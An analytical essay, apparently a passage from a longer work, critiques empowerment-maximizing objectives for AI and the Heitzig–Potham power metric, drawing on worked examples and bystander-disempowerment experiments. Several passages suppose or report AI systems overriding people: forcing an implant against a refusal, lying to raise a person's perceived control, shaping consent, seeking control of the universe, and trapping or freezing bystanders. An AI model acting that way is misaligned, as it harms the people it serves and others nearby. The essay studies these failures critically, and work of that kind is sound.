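JenniferRM imagined living for 500 years with an AI that maximized her empowerment, then deciding that she no longer consented to be in the world. Her death would reduce her empowerment to zero. Cannell replied that an AI devoted solely to her empowerment would always oppose her giving up, but that she might by then be powerful enough for its opposition not to matter. He added that an AI devoted to all of humanity might accept some suicides because humanity's total empowerment would hardly fall. JenniferRM answered that the design had failed if she had to overpower or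 negotiate with the AI to get something she might validly want. The same conflict would arise if she wanted to give up only some of her power. Cannell's point about the total is also doubtful, because a maximizer accepts even a small loss only when preventing it would reduce the total by more.

Cannell later argued that opposing suicide counts in favor of empowerment. He argued that an AI would also prevent suicide if it followed coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In his main example, a cosmic ray gives a happy man called Bob a brain tumor that makes him suicidal. Before the tumor, Bob would have wanted the AI to intervene, and afterward he would probably accept a cure. Cannell thinks that most people who want to die, perhaps nearly all, would choose an end to their suffering instead if they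 could have it.

This is a good reason to offer treatment and to protect people in a crisis that may pass. But it relies on what Bob would want, and the empowerment score would be the same even if he had always asked others not to intervene. The argument also doesn't fit JenniferRM's example, in which nobody is ill. Another commenter noted that several countries allow euthanasia. In a more ordinary case, many legal systems let a dying patient refuse a ventilator if she understands the consequences, whereas an AI that maximized her empowerment would have a reason to keep her on one while there was any chance of recovery.

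### When refusal counts as an option

A defender of empowerment can reply that refusing is also an action, so maximizing empowerment already protects it. Cannell says that an AI truly seeking to empower someone would also give her power over the AI. In some cases the calculation supports him. Suppose a woman could reach 64 states with a brain implant and 8 other states without it. If she can choose either within the horizon, she can reach 72 states, which is 6.17 bits of empowerment. If the AI installs the implant permanently without asking, she can reach only 64, which is 6 bits. The AI therefore scores higher by leaving the choice to her.

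The result changes if her refusal is final and the AI expects her to refuse. The table shows her total empowerment over ten periods in three cases.

| What happens | First period | Each later period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI installs the implant permanently | 6 bits | 6 bits | 60 |
| She decides, and refuses for good | 6.17 bits | 3 bits | 33.2 |
| The offer stays open and she can always change her mind | 6.17 bits | 6.17 bits | 61.7 |

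If the offer can stay open, a maximizer will keep it open forever. Most people could accept that, though someone who wanted to settle the matter might tire of it. If the offer has to close, forcing the implant on her scores nearly twice as high as respecting her refusal. So the reply works only when she can reverse her choice. Declining a last chance of treatment is irreversible, and people particularly want the final say over such choices.

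The protection is limited even when a choice is reversible, because the option to refuse adds only 0.17 bits here. If asking would delay the operation, and operating at once would let her reach 80 states (6.32 bits) instead of 64, the AI would operate without asking. The protection is also weakest for people who want a simple life, because refusing adds few states to their count.

The value of the power to refuse also depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If the implant has no effect for a year and the AI looks one month ahead, accepting and refusing lead to the same states, so the power to refuse is worth nothing. A longer horizon would make the refusal count, but it would also include all the losses that follow from an irreversible refusal, such as switching off a helpful AI for good.

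### The person as she is, or an idealized version

An AI that aims to increase people's abilities has to decide whether to measure what someone can do as she is or what an ideally rational person could do in her place. The choice affects whether it should tie Ulysses to the mast. If left free, he would steer toward the Sirens and die, so under the first measure tying him up preserves his future abilities. Under the second it only restricts him, because an ideally rational person could hear the song and sail past.

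In another online exchange about empowerment, a critic listed restrictions that seem sensible even though they remove options, such as fences beside stairs, electrical sockets that cover live wires and some limits on the sale of dangerous drugs. The critic argued that a perfectly rational person would not need protection from simple, avoidable mistakes, so the AI needs a model of human irrationality to justify the fence, and building one is most of the difficulty of getting an AI to do what people want. A defender of empowerment replied that the AI needs no such model, because it should calculate a child's empowerment from its own knowledge of the world, not hers. It can predict that she might fall, and death or disability would remove far more of her options than the fence does.

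That reply accounts for the child's ignorance but still depends on a model of her limits. However well the AI understands stairs, a child who can walk could in principle keep away from the edge, so the fence raises her score only if the AI predicts that she will stumble or forget. Once it can make such predictions about a child, it can make them about adults, who also make foreseeable mistakes with money, drink and marriage.

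Restricting a child is usually justified because she can't understand the choice, not just because her parents are wiser. If greater wisdom were enough, a sufficiently wise AI could treat every adult as a child. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk of falling, others should warn him and let him decide. An AI that maximized the man's empowerment might also warn him first, but if he went ahead, it would still have a reason to pull him back, because he could still fall.

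The AI could instead calculate a person's empowerment from her own beliefs. Suppose a woman in a closed room comes to believe that a lever opens the door. Her score rises whether or not the lever works, so the AI could raise it by lying to her. She would stop trusting the AI if she found out, which gives her some protection, but only against lies she can detect.

Idealizing people could also make them more alike. Steiner worried about this and compared changing values to water running to the ocean. He thought requiring the AI to preserve his identity would only limit which changes it could make. Cannell partly accepted a milder version of the worry, in which the AI erases the differences between a person and "the maximally longtermist version of you". He added that people would probably focus much more on the long term anyway if they had far more knowledge and time to think.

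Cannell's comment on the *Reaction* post suggests how much individuality this could take away. He wrote that all agents with a discount factor of 1 are in some sense indistinguishable because they all have the same best plan, to take control of the universe. The post's author also worried that an AI's model of people's preferences would always be incomplete, and that maximizing based on it could lead the AI to intrude on people and change them. Even if an AI correctly predicted that a wiser version of someone would choose to be more patient, it would still not have her agreement.

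### Agreement that the AI has shaped

Requiring the AI to obtain consent would give it a reason to get people to say yes. If it persuades them by hiding alternatives or exploiting a weakness, their agreement means little, because consent has to be the person's own decision.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew raised a related problem in 2023 for AI systems that aim only to do what people intend. They argue that such systems can reshape people's intentions, and that people lack biological and psychological mechanisms to protect them from losing agency. We feel pain when we are injured, but a driver feels nothing comparable when she is forgetting how to find her way. She may want an app's directions every time she asks for them, and ten years later be unable to cross her own city without the app.

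*Position* (2024) revises a 2023 paper that concluded that preserving people's long-term agency may be a more robust standard than following their intentions. The 2023 paper also showed that agency can decline in simple simulations where the AI uses temporal-difference learning, which improves predictions of future reward by comparing each prediction with the next. The revision extends the argument to truthful AI systems but is more cautious about the remedy, claiming only that agency preservation "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for". The 2023 paper stated the need for separation without that qualification.

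Both versions define agency-preserving interaction formally, and the 2023 definition focuses on forward-looking evaluations of agency. An assistant that made such evaluations would consider how the driver's abilities will develop as well as whether she wants directions now. This is a good reason to consider more than her immediate requests. But the 2023 paper also argues that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly make these evaluations, which brings back the problem of paternalism. The AI might conclude that retiring will reduce the surgeon's agency. It could then tell her so and help her retire anyway, or it could obstruct her plans. Evaluating her future agency does not settle which of these the AI may do.

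## Whether everyone's control can be raised at once

An AI that served everybody would face a difficulty that an AI serving one person would not, because people share houses, roads and budgets, and what one of them does changes what the others can do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes control over a shared variable as a limited resource. If one agent has full control of the variable, the other has none. This happens in Salge and Polani's simulation of the safety switch, where the person gains control over the robot's position in the same ring where the robot loses it.

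If all control worked like this, the total would be fixed and an AI could only redistribute it. Salge and colleagues describe some shared environments where one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, but also others where agents that each maximize their own empowerment all end up with a lot. Both descriptions assume that one can compare the agents' scores before and after, and perhaps add them up. A simple example shows that the sum can be misleading.

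### One lamp and two switches

Ana and Ben each have a switch for the same lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up. If Ana knows how Ben has set his switch, she can turn the lamp on or off, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. The same is true of Ben if he knows how Ana has set hers. But if each sets their switch by a coin toss that the other can't see, neither can change the lamp's 50% chance of being on, so each has 0 bits.

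The first pair of scores adds up to 2 bits, although a lamp that is either on or off can carry only 1. Each score correctly measures what one person could do if the other's switch stayed put. But if Ana wants the lamp on and Ben wants it off, only one of them can get their way, so the sum counts the same bit twice.

Effective empowerment avoids the double counting. When two people choose independently and neither sees the other's choice, their scores can't add up to more than the information both choices together carry about the lamp, which is at most 1 bit. If Ana sets her switch at random and Ben always leaves his down, she has 1 bit and he has 0, as Salge and Polani's remark implies. But these scores depend on people's habits. An AI could transfer the whole bit from Ana to Ben, without touching the wiring, by getting her to leave her switch alone and him to set his by tossing a coin.

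The discrepancy grows with the number of people. Suppose a majority vote decides whether a public lamp is on, and everyone votes by tossing a coin. A voter who knows the other votes has 1 bit of empowerment if those votes are tied and 0 otherwise. A voter who doesn't know them has a little influence every time. The table gives the total in bits for several arrangements. Its last column treats everyone as a single agent who makes all the choices.

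| Arrangement | Each knows the others' choices | Others' choices are random and unseen | Everyone as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one lamp, two switches | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One person controls a public lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three people vote on a public lamp | 1.5 (average) | 0.57 | 1 |
| 1,000,001 people vote on a public lamp | about 798 (average) | 0.46 | 1 |
| Two people with a lamp each | 2 | 2 | 2 |

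If people can't see each other's votes, putting one person in charge of the public lamp scores more than twice as high as letting a million people vote. If everyone knows the other votes, the same voting rule for the same lamp scores about 800 times as high as putting one person in charge. So an AI told to maximize the sum might favor either democracy or dictatorship, depending on what its designers assumed people know about each other.

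Real people usually know something about what others will do. If Ben leaves his switch down nine times in ten, Ana has 0.53 bits of empowerment. Salge and Polani also found that empowerment depended on prediction when they changed only the robot's model of how a person would move. With a more accurate model, the robot's empowerment differed more sharply between good and bad positions, and they note that a robot could keep more empowerment near a person it could reliably predict. An AI that maximized everyone's empowerment would therefore have a reason to make people predictable to one another. It might do this by helping them share their plans or by making their habits more rigid, and most people would welcome only the first.

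People also react to each other. If Ben can see the lamp and always switches it off again, Ana has no lasting control over it, even if she knows how his switch is set now. Salge and Polani say they did not consider true multi-agent empowerment, because their fixed action sequences don't allow for such reactions.

### Letting the agents' assumptions settle

One way to remove the arbitrary choice is to work out what the agents should assume about each other. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model from communication theory called an interference channel, in which several senders transmit at once and each receiver picks up the other senders' signals as noise. Here, each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions are noise. The method starts with a guess about the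 hypothetical actions that each agent uses to measure its control, then adjusts them one agent at a time until no agent could get a higher score by changing only its own. The result is a Nash equilibrium, which gives each agent a definite score.

Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which the procedure reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point, but the two-switch lamp has many equilibria. If Ana's hypothetical choices are coin tosses, Ben scores 0 whatever he does, so he has no reason to change. Ana's score can be anything from 0 to 1 bit, depending on how predictable Ben is. An equilibrium therefore removes the double counting but doesn't always produce a single total.

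In one simulation, two agents each try to maximize their own empowerment. Each can apply a turning force to its own pendulum, and an elastic tendon connects the pendulums' tips. When one agent is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and stay there while the tendon holds the other one back. When the agents are about equally strong, both pendulums can stand upright, but each agent then usually has less empowerment than a dominant agent would have. If the right-hand agent instead maximizes the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum can get upright in many cases where its agent would otherwise be too weak.

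The other simulation has a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbors. With only this tendency, they soon all head the same way, and their average empowerment falls because each has less control over its own direction. When every agent also maximizes its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the average stays much higher. So total control isn't always fixed, and agents can raise it without a central planner.

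Shah and colleagues also had a flock of 100 serve a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, but the other agents gave up their own freedom of direction, lining up with each other while the leader moved against them. The equilibrium provides empowerment scores, but an AI that served everyone would also need a rule for using them to compare this arrangement with the two streams.

### Giving everyone a separate world

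Giving Ana and Ben a private lamp each stops them from interfering with each other. Each then has 1 bit, whatever they know about the other's choice, and they can use both bits at once. Replacing the shared lamp with private ones raises the sum by 2 bits if their choices are random and unseen. The sum stays the same only if each knows the other's choice, because the shared lamp already scored 2 in that case, even though they couldn't use both bits at once.

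Giving each person separate control raises total empowerment much more in large groups. If a million people vote on a public lamp without knowing each other's votes, their total empowerment is less than half a bit. If each person has a private lamp instead, the total is a million bits. An AI that maximized the total on this assumption would have a strong reason to replace things that people decide together, such as a park, with things that each person controls alone.

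Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes separating people almost as completely as possible. His aim is to align an AI with everyone's values rather than to maximize empowerment. He divides the task into learning each person's values, combining them and building a system that acts on the result. He proposes to skip the second step because he thinks people's values probably can't be combined without sacrificing somebody's interests. Instead, a superintelligence would run a separate simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to what that person wants. The other inhabitants could be simulated characters without consciousness. People could visit each other's universes or agree to share one, with the option of a "divorce".

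The proposal would score extremely well on the sum of everyone's empowerment, at least if the measure concerns what people later perceive. Distance, scarcity and Ben's actions limit Ana's plans in the physical world, but they wouldn't in her own simulated universe. An imitation of Ben that responded to her more reliably than he does would even raise her score, although she might care a great deal that it wasn't him. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. Forgetting might spare them distress, but it would also stop them from reconsidering whether they wanted to be there.

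People in separate universes would still compete for control, because the universes all run on the same physical computers and more computing power would allow a richer universe with more for its owner to do. Yampolskiy lists the division of resources among the universes as an unsolved problem, along with the effect on people of living in a "fake" world. He also worries that some people might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world. In his proposal, the superintelligence prevents this. People would then have little power over the machines their lives depended on, despite their great power inside their simulations.

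*Optimizing for Agency?*, a question posted on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a milder version. It imagines a superintelligence that gives every intelligent being a surrounding domain where it can do whatever it likes. Each domain extends until it meets someone else's. A hungry person asks for a burrito and a drone delivers it. If someone walking across a field wants a house there, robots build one. If someone else wants the field left as it is, the AI helps the two negotiate, without manipulating either.

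According to the post, both people will leave the negotiation with their agency still maximized, perhaps because the house goes somewhere else. This is plausible if another site would do just as well. But if both care about this particular field, at least one of them has to give something up, and the bargain will depend on what happens if they fail to agree. The builder has to make an attractive offer if the field stays empty by default, while the other person has to make one if the house goes up by default. The idea that one person's domain ends where another's begins doesn't determine where the boundary lies, so the AI would need something like a law of property before it could apply this idea.

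The post also says that everyone might end up in a simulation, because the AI could then give each person their own world. People would ideally be free to leave and act in the physical world. That freedom is attractive, but anyone who used it would again share a world with other people and their fields.

### When everyone has control and nobody likes the result

Even perfectly separate domains can produce results that everyone dislikes, because people care about what happens in each other's lives. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved this for a very small amount of personal control. He had in mind choices such as whether to sleep on one's back or one's belly, which should be a person's own business even if the neighbors have strong opinions. He considered methods for turning individual preferences into a social choice, and asked for three things:

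- *Unrestricted domain:* the method works whatever preferences people have.
- *The Pareto principle:* if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- *Minimal liberalism:* at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options, which means that society prefers whichever of the two that person prefers.

No method can satisfy all three and always identify a best option. Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. According to Econlib, an economics website, Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

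| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Liberalism lets Prude decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so society must prefer that nobody reads it. It also lets Lewd decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so society must prefer that Lewd reads it. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, and the Pareto principle requires society to agree. Society therefore prefers nobody to Prude, Prude to Lewd, and Lewd to nobody, so whichever option it picks, there is another it prefers.

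An AI that maximized empowerment would avoid this circle, because it ignores preferences and so doesn't have to satisfy the Pareto principle. It could protect each man's control over his own reading. Prude would then leave the book alone and Lewd would read it, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead. The paradox therefore shows that an AI could give people complete control over their own affairs and still produce an outcome that all of them like less than another available outcome. It doesn't show that everyone's empowerment is an incoherent quantity.

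The two men could make a deal, and in a passage that Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes, they agree that Prude alone will read the book. But each man has a reason to break the agreement. Once Lewd has promised not to read the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, and if he does, Lewd would rather read it. A reliable deal therefore requires both men to give up control that the AI is trying to protect. A maximizer might allow binding agreements in general, because the ability to make them is a valuable option, but it would have a reason to discourage people from using that ability.

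Saari and Petron (2006) offer a different solution in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, in which a person is decisive only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. (An externality is an effect on someone who isn't party to the choice.) In Sen's example, Lewd's decision to read takes Prude from his first choice to his last, and Prude's decision not to read does the same to Lewd. If such effects count as strong, neither man gets to decide. This removes the contradiction, but it makes a person's freedom depend on how much other people mind what she does, which the idea of a private sphere was supposed to prevent.

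More refined descriptions of people's rights don't necessarily help. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved a version of the theorem in which rights can conflict with unanimous preferences even if people can understand and describe the same events differently.

Separate universes would satisfy Prude only by deceiving him. His universe could contain an imitation of Lewd who never touched the book, while the real Lewd read it in another universe. Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are better for every agent who does not want others to be served worse. Prude might say that he wants to protect Lewd, not to deprive him, but Lewd still wants something different for himself.

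### When helping one person costs another

The lamp and the novel are invented cases. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often an assistant that helps its user takes control away from a bystander who shares the same space. To measure this loss, which they call *bystander disempowerment*, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving less weight to later moments. They then subtract the total with the trained assistant from the total with a reference assistant. If the bystander gets 10 bits with the reference assistant and 7 with the trained one, the disempowerment is 3 bits.

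They also prove a theorem about when such a loss occurs. It concerns trade-off actions, which improve the user's prospects for empowerment and worsen the bystander's. For example, an assistant might repeatedly close a passage the bystander needs because this helps the user. Suppose that, after weighting for time, the trained assistant takes four more such actions per episode than the reference assistant, and each worsens the bystander's prospects by at least half a bit. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits from these actions, and if everything else the assistant does restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least half a bit worse off. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, since it assumes that the losses exceed the gains, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

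Yang and colleagues built a test environment called Disempower-Grid, where a user and a bystander walk toward their own goals on a five-by-five grid with boxes and walls in their way. Whenever one of them reaches a goal, a new one appears. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four types of assistant. The first has a body and can push boxes next to it, and the second can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box anywhere. The fourth can do the same and also freeze the bystander for three steps.

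For every layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help her reach her goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although they gave the assistant the goal. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | User empowerment | Goal inference |
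|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the two assistants without bodies. When it could freeze the bystander, the goal-directed assistant disempowered him in almost every layout. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated his movements as interference with the user's goal. They think the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze him because it calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, and so already allowed for his movements.

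The reference assistant may also partly explain the low figure of 27%. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander if freezing is one of its possible actions. A trained assistant that rarely freezes him can then look harmless by comparison, even if it makes him worse off than he would be with no assistant.

The other rates are harder to interpret. Under the definition, even a tiny loss counts as disempowerment. If the rates were calculated that way, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could produce a loss in about half the layouts by chance. The layouts also make losses more likely. The user starts in a place where boxes can trap her, while the program puts the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so he tends to start with more freedom to lose. The experiment shows that a helpful assistant can disempower a bystander without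 intending to, but the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates of how often this would happen in homes or offices.

The cases with the largest losses show how helping the user can harm the bystander. One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it. One that could move any box left the bystander shut in a corner, because freeing him would not have helped the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever he tried to move near the user. Only this last assistant directly attacked the bystander's ability to act. The others treated him as part of the environment, which is how Cannell expects a dangerous AI to treat humans.

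These assistants were far from superintelligent, and they looked only three steps ahead. The calculation estimated how much an agent's first action affected its own position three steps later, assuming that everyone otherwise moved at random. The user and the bystander were programs that followed the shortest path to their goals, and the bystander never learned to avoid or resist the assistant, though a person might. A more capable assistant might find ways to help the user without making anyone else worse off, or it might become much better at keeping other people out of the user's way. The results don't show a steady trend in either direction as the assistant's abilities increase.

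### Adding the bystander's score, or pooling everyone's actions

If an assistant harms bystanders because its objective leaves out their empowerment, an obvious remedy is to include it. Yang and colleagues tried this with joint empowerment, which adds the user's and the bystander's scores with equal weight. They used 110 new layouts in which the user and the bystander each had to pick up a key before entering a goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander.

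Joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander also reached his goals more often, but the user, whom the assistant was meant to help, reached hers less often. Both changes were statistically significant. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, both people were still better off than with an assistant that acted at random.

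Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whose assistant it is. Someone who buys a robot to carry her shopping might reasonably expect it to favor her within limits, but a robot that a city installs in a public square should not favor anybody. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct set of weights. They also point out that the assistant would need to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic when there are many bystanders. Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, though an objective that gives extra weight to people with little power would reduce this problem.

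Yang and colleagues credit the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but that paper instead treats the whole group as a single organism and calculates the capacity of the channel from everyone's combined actions to the next state of the world. The last column of the lamp table does the same. This pooled measure can't count the same bit twice, and it gives the two-switch lamp 1 bit regardless of what Ana and Ben know about each other.

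Pooled empowerment also helped artificial agents work together. Van der Heiden and colleagues added it to the ordinary task reward so that agents would respond to what their partners did rather than what they expected them to do. In one test, three agents had to cover three landmarks without being told who should go where. They succeeded in 95.9% of episodes with the extra term and 80.5% without it, and the collision rate fell from 53.3% to 13.3%. In a driving simulation with three cars, the collision rate at junctions fell from 12.7% to 5.6%. Cars that are about to collide have little room to maneuver, so an objective that preserves the group's control rewards them for keeping their distance.

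These agents already shared a task, and the reward guided how they used their control. People often want incompatible things, and then it matters who has the control, which the pooled measure doesn't record. If Ana and Ben each control one lamp, the pooled score is 2 bits. If Ana takes control of both lamps, leaving Ben with none, the score is still 2 bits.

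## A redesigned objective based on attainable goals

Adding people's scores can count the same control twice, and pooling their actions hides who has that control. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, developed the most detailed alternative. Their objective measures each person's power separately and gives the most weight to those with the least. They presented it with a small experiment in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and in 2026 they reworked the mathematics to show which parts follow from stated axioms.

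Two objections to channel capacity as a measure of empowerment are that it has no clear connection to getting what one wants and that it assumes people never make mistakes. The *human power metric* starts instead from how likely a person would be to get a particular thing if she wanted it. The AI estimates this for every goal she might have, without guessing which one she actually has.

### From possible goals to one person's power

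A goal here is a set of states of the world that would count as success, such as all the states in which a woman is home by six. Every state must belong to at least one goal. The AI also needs a model of how the world works and a model of how she would pursue each goal, including her habits, her mistakes and what she expects of others.

The first equation measures her capability C to attain one goal from state s:

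C(s) = 1 if s fulfills the goal; otherwise C(s) = γ_h × the expected value of C in the next state

If everything ends without success, C is 0. So C is the chance that she attains the goal, reduced for delay by her discount factor γ_h. For example, if γ_h is 0.99 and she is certain to attain the goal in five steps, C is 0.95. If she instead has an 80% chance of attaining it at that step and no chance at any other, C is 0.76. The calculation uses the AI's planned behavior and averages other people's behavior over all the goals they might have.

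The second equation combines her capabilities into her individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over her possible goals

If she can attain any of four goals for certain, she has 2 bits, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. At ζ = 2, four goals that she could attain half the time each add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits. At ζ = 1, the same four goals would count as much as two certain ones.

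The metric also distinguishes control that a person can use in practice from control that is only theoretical. Controls that work nine times in ten and controls that do the opposite nine times in ten both give 0.53 bits of empowerment. On the new metric with ζ = 2, a person scores 0.70 bits with the first set of controls. She scores the same with the reversed controls if she knows they are reversed, but −5.6 bits if she doesn't, because she keeps steering the wrong way.

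A person's score can be negative by design. At ζ = 2, it is −2 bits if chance picks one of four outcomes whatever she does, and +2 bits if she picks the outcome herself. Heitzig and Potham give this symmetry as one reason for choosing ζ = 2.

When outcomes are certain, though, the metric still only counts how many goals a person can attain. One of its axioms requires every goal to count equally, so a person who can choose among eight painful illnesses has 3 bits if each illness is on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which could keep most illnesses off it. They acknowledge that a goal described in many variations would then outweigh a goal described once. They suggest avoiding this by making every state a goal, but that brings back the problem of the town with 1,000 breakfast cereals.

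### Combining people, moments and possible futures

The third equation gives the power of everybody at one moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

Each person contributes 2^(−ξI), which is large when she has little power and shrinks toward zero as she gains more. The AI tries to make the total small. With ξ (xi) at 1, two people with 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If one has 2 bits and the other none, the total is ¼ + 1 and P falls to −0.32, although they still have 2 bits between them. Since nobody's contribution is negative, adding a person never raises P.

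The inequality aversion ξ determines how strongly the AI protects a person's last binary choice. Suppose ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit each. Their contributions add up to 4 × ¼ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, her contribution alone is 1, so no gain to the other three can make up for her loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection holds against k others who start at 1 bit whenever k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

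In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ at 1, which protects her last choice against gains to only one other person. Raising two others from 1 bit each to more than 2 would outweigh taking it away. Neither paper works out the case of the whole world, but by the same inequality, protecting one person against 8 billion others with 1 bit each would need a ξ of about 33. The AI would then serve almost only the weakest, because a tiny gain to someone with 1 bit would count as much as the same gain to each of 8.6 billion people with 2 bits.

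A much lower ξ is enough if most people start with more. If the 8 billion others have 17 bits each, which means reliable access to about 131,000 goals, a ξ of 2 protects her. But it doesn't give her an absolute right, because taking her last bit to lift someone else from 0 bits to 2 would still raise the score.

The formula also still favors giving people separate worlds. Suppose Ana and Ben have switches for the same lamp and can't see each other's. Each has a 50% chance of getting the lamp the way they want it. That gives each of them −1 bit at ζ = 2, and P is −2 at ξ = 1. Giving Ana sole control raises P to −1.32, because she gains and Ben still has his 50% chance. Giving them a private lamp each raises it to 0.

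The fourth equation extends the score over time and uncertainty:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_rᵘ × 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ]

Here Pᵤ is everyone's power u steps from now, γ_r is the AI's discount factor, and E is the average over possible futures. A higher η (eta) favors power that is steady over time, and a higher ρ (rho) favors safe plans over gambles. With η and ρ at 1 and no discounting, a plan that gives a P of 2 now and 2 later scores 1. A plan that gives 0 now and 4 later scores −0.09, and even unlimited power later could raise that score only to 0. This gives some protection against an AI that always makes people save. But over a long future, small improvements at many later moments can still outweigh a loss today.

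The order of these steps affects how fair the result is. The AI combines people first and moments second, so it takes into account how power is spread at each moment, but not who has the least. If one of two people has 4 bits at any moment and the other has none, L is the same whether they take turns or the same person always has none. Heitzig and Potham also give a version that first adds up each person's power over her lifetime, and it ranks taking turns higher when inequality aversion is above 1. They kept the people-first order mainly for practical reasons, including that it gives a measure of everyone's power at each moment.

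In the fifth equation, the AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r × Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects after that action. At β_r = 5, an action worth one bit more is 32 times as likely. This is *soft maximization*, which means choosing higher-scoring actions more often without always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham use it because the metric "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power, which full maximization might drive to terrible values. The drawback is that bad actions keep some probability. At β_r = 5, an action worth 4 bits less than the best one is still about a millionth as likely, every time it is available. They give the example of a robot that might press a switch that destroys the world.

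### What the axioms settle

The table separates the parts of the objective that the axioms force from the parts that the designers choose.

| Step | Forced by the axioms | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Goal attainment, C | An expected value, apart from how it is rescaled | The simplest rescaling, with a constant γ_h |
| Individual power, I | The logarithm of a sum of C^ζ, with ζ above 1 | ζ = 2 |
| Everyone's power, P | The logarithm of a sum of 2^(−ξI), with ξ above 0 | The size of ξ |
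| Long-term power, L | One of three forms for time, and one of three for uncertainty | The forms that penalize uneven and uncertain power |
| Behavior | None beyond making higher-scoring actions likelier | The exponential rule and the size of β_r |

Much of the formula's form comes from two axioms. *Delay invariance* requires that reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking, and it leads to the exponent ζ. *Composition additivity* requires that a person's power in two unrelated parts of her life adds up, and it leads to the logarithm. For combining everyone's power, a further axiom states that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. The formula then needs only one more assumption, either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, or that some losses are so great that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset them.

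Heitzig and Potham call their choices for the first equation "pragmatic". They concede that some of their demands about inequality may seem extreme, but defend them on the grounds that every individual has certain minimal rights. The proofs are useful because they show which assumption a critic would have to reject, but they don't give values for ξ, η, ρ and the discount factors. How the AI treats a minority or a future generation depends on those values.

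### Menus, confirmations and commitments

An AI that maximized channel capacity would offer people as many distinguishable options as possible. The new metric favors a limited number, because people make mistakes when they choose. In the model, a person choosing from k options picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. The metric is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2.

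| Options offered | Chance she picks the one she wants | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

Most people would probably rather have five options and a high chance of getting what they want than 19 options and an almost even chance of a mistake. Better judgment (a higher β) doesn't fix this at ζ = 2, because the AI responds by offering more options, and the success rate falls still closer to 50%. Raising ζ to 5 would shorten the menu to about five options. How well the metric prevents overload therefore depends on how well its designers choose ζ. The metric also treats every wrong choice as equally likely and equally bad, although real menus often include similar options.

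Human error also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a woman wants the robot to do one of two things, gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and has a discount factor of 0.99. Her capability to get what she wants is 0.891 if the robot acts on her first order, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham calculated that two confirmations were best because they didn't discount the time of the successful round.

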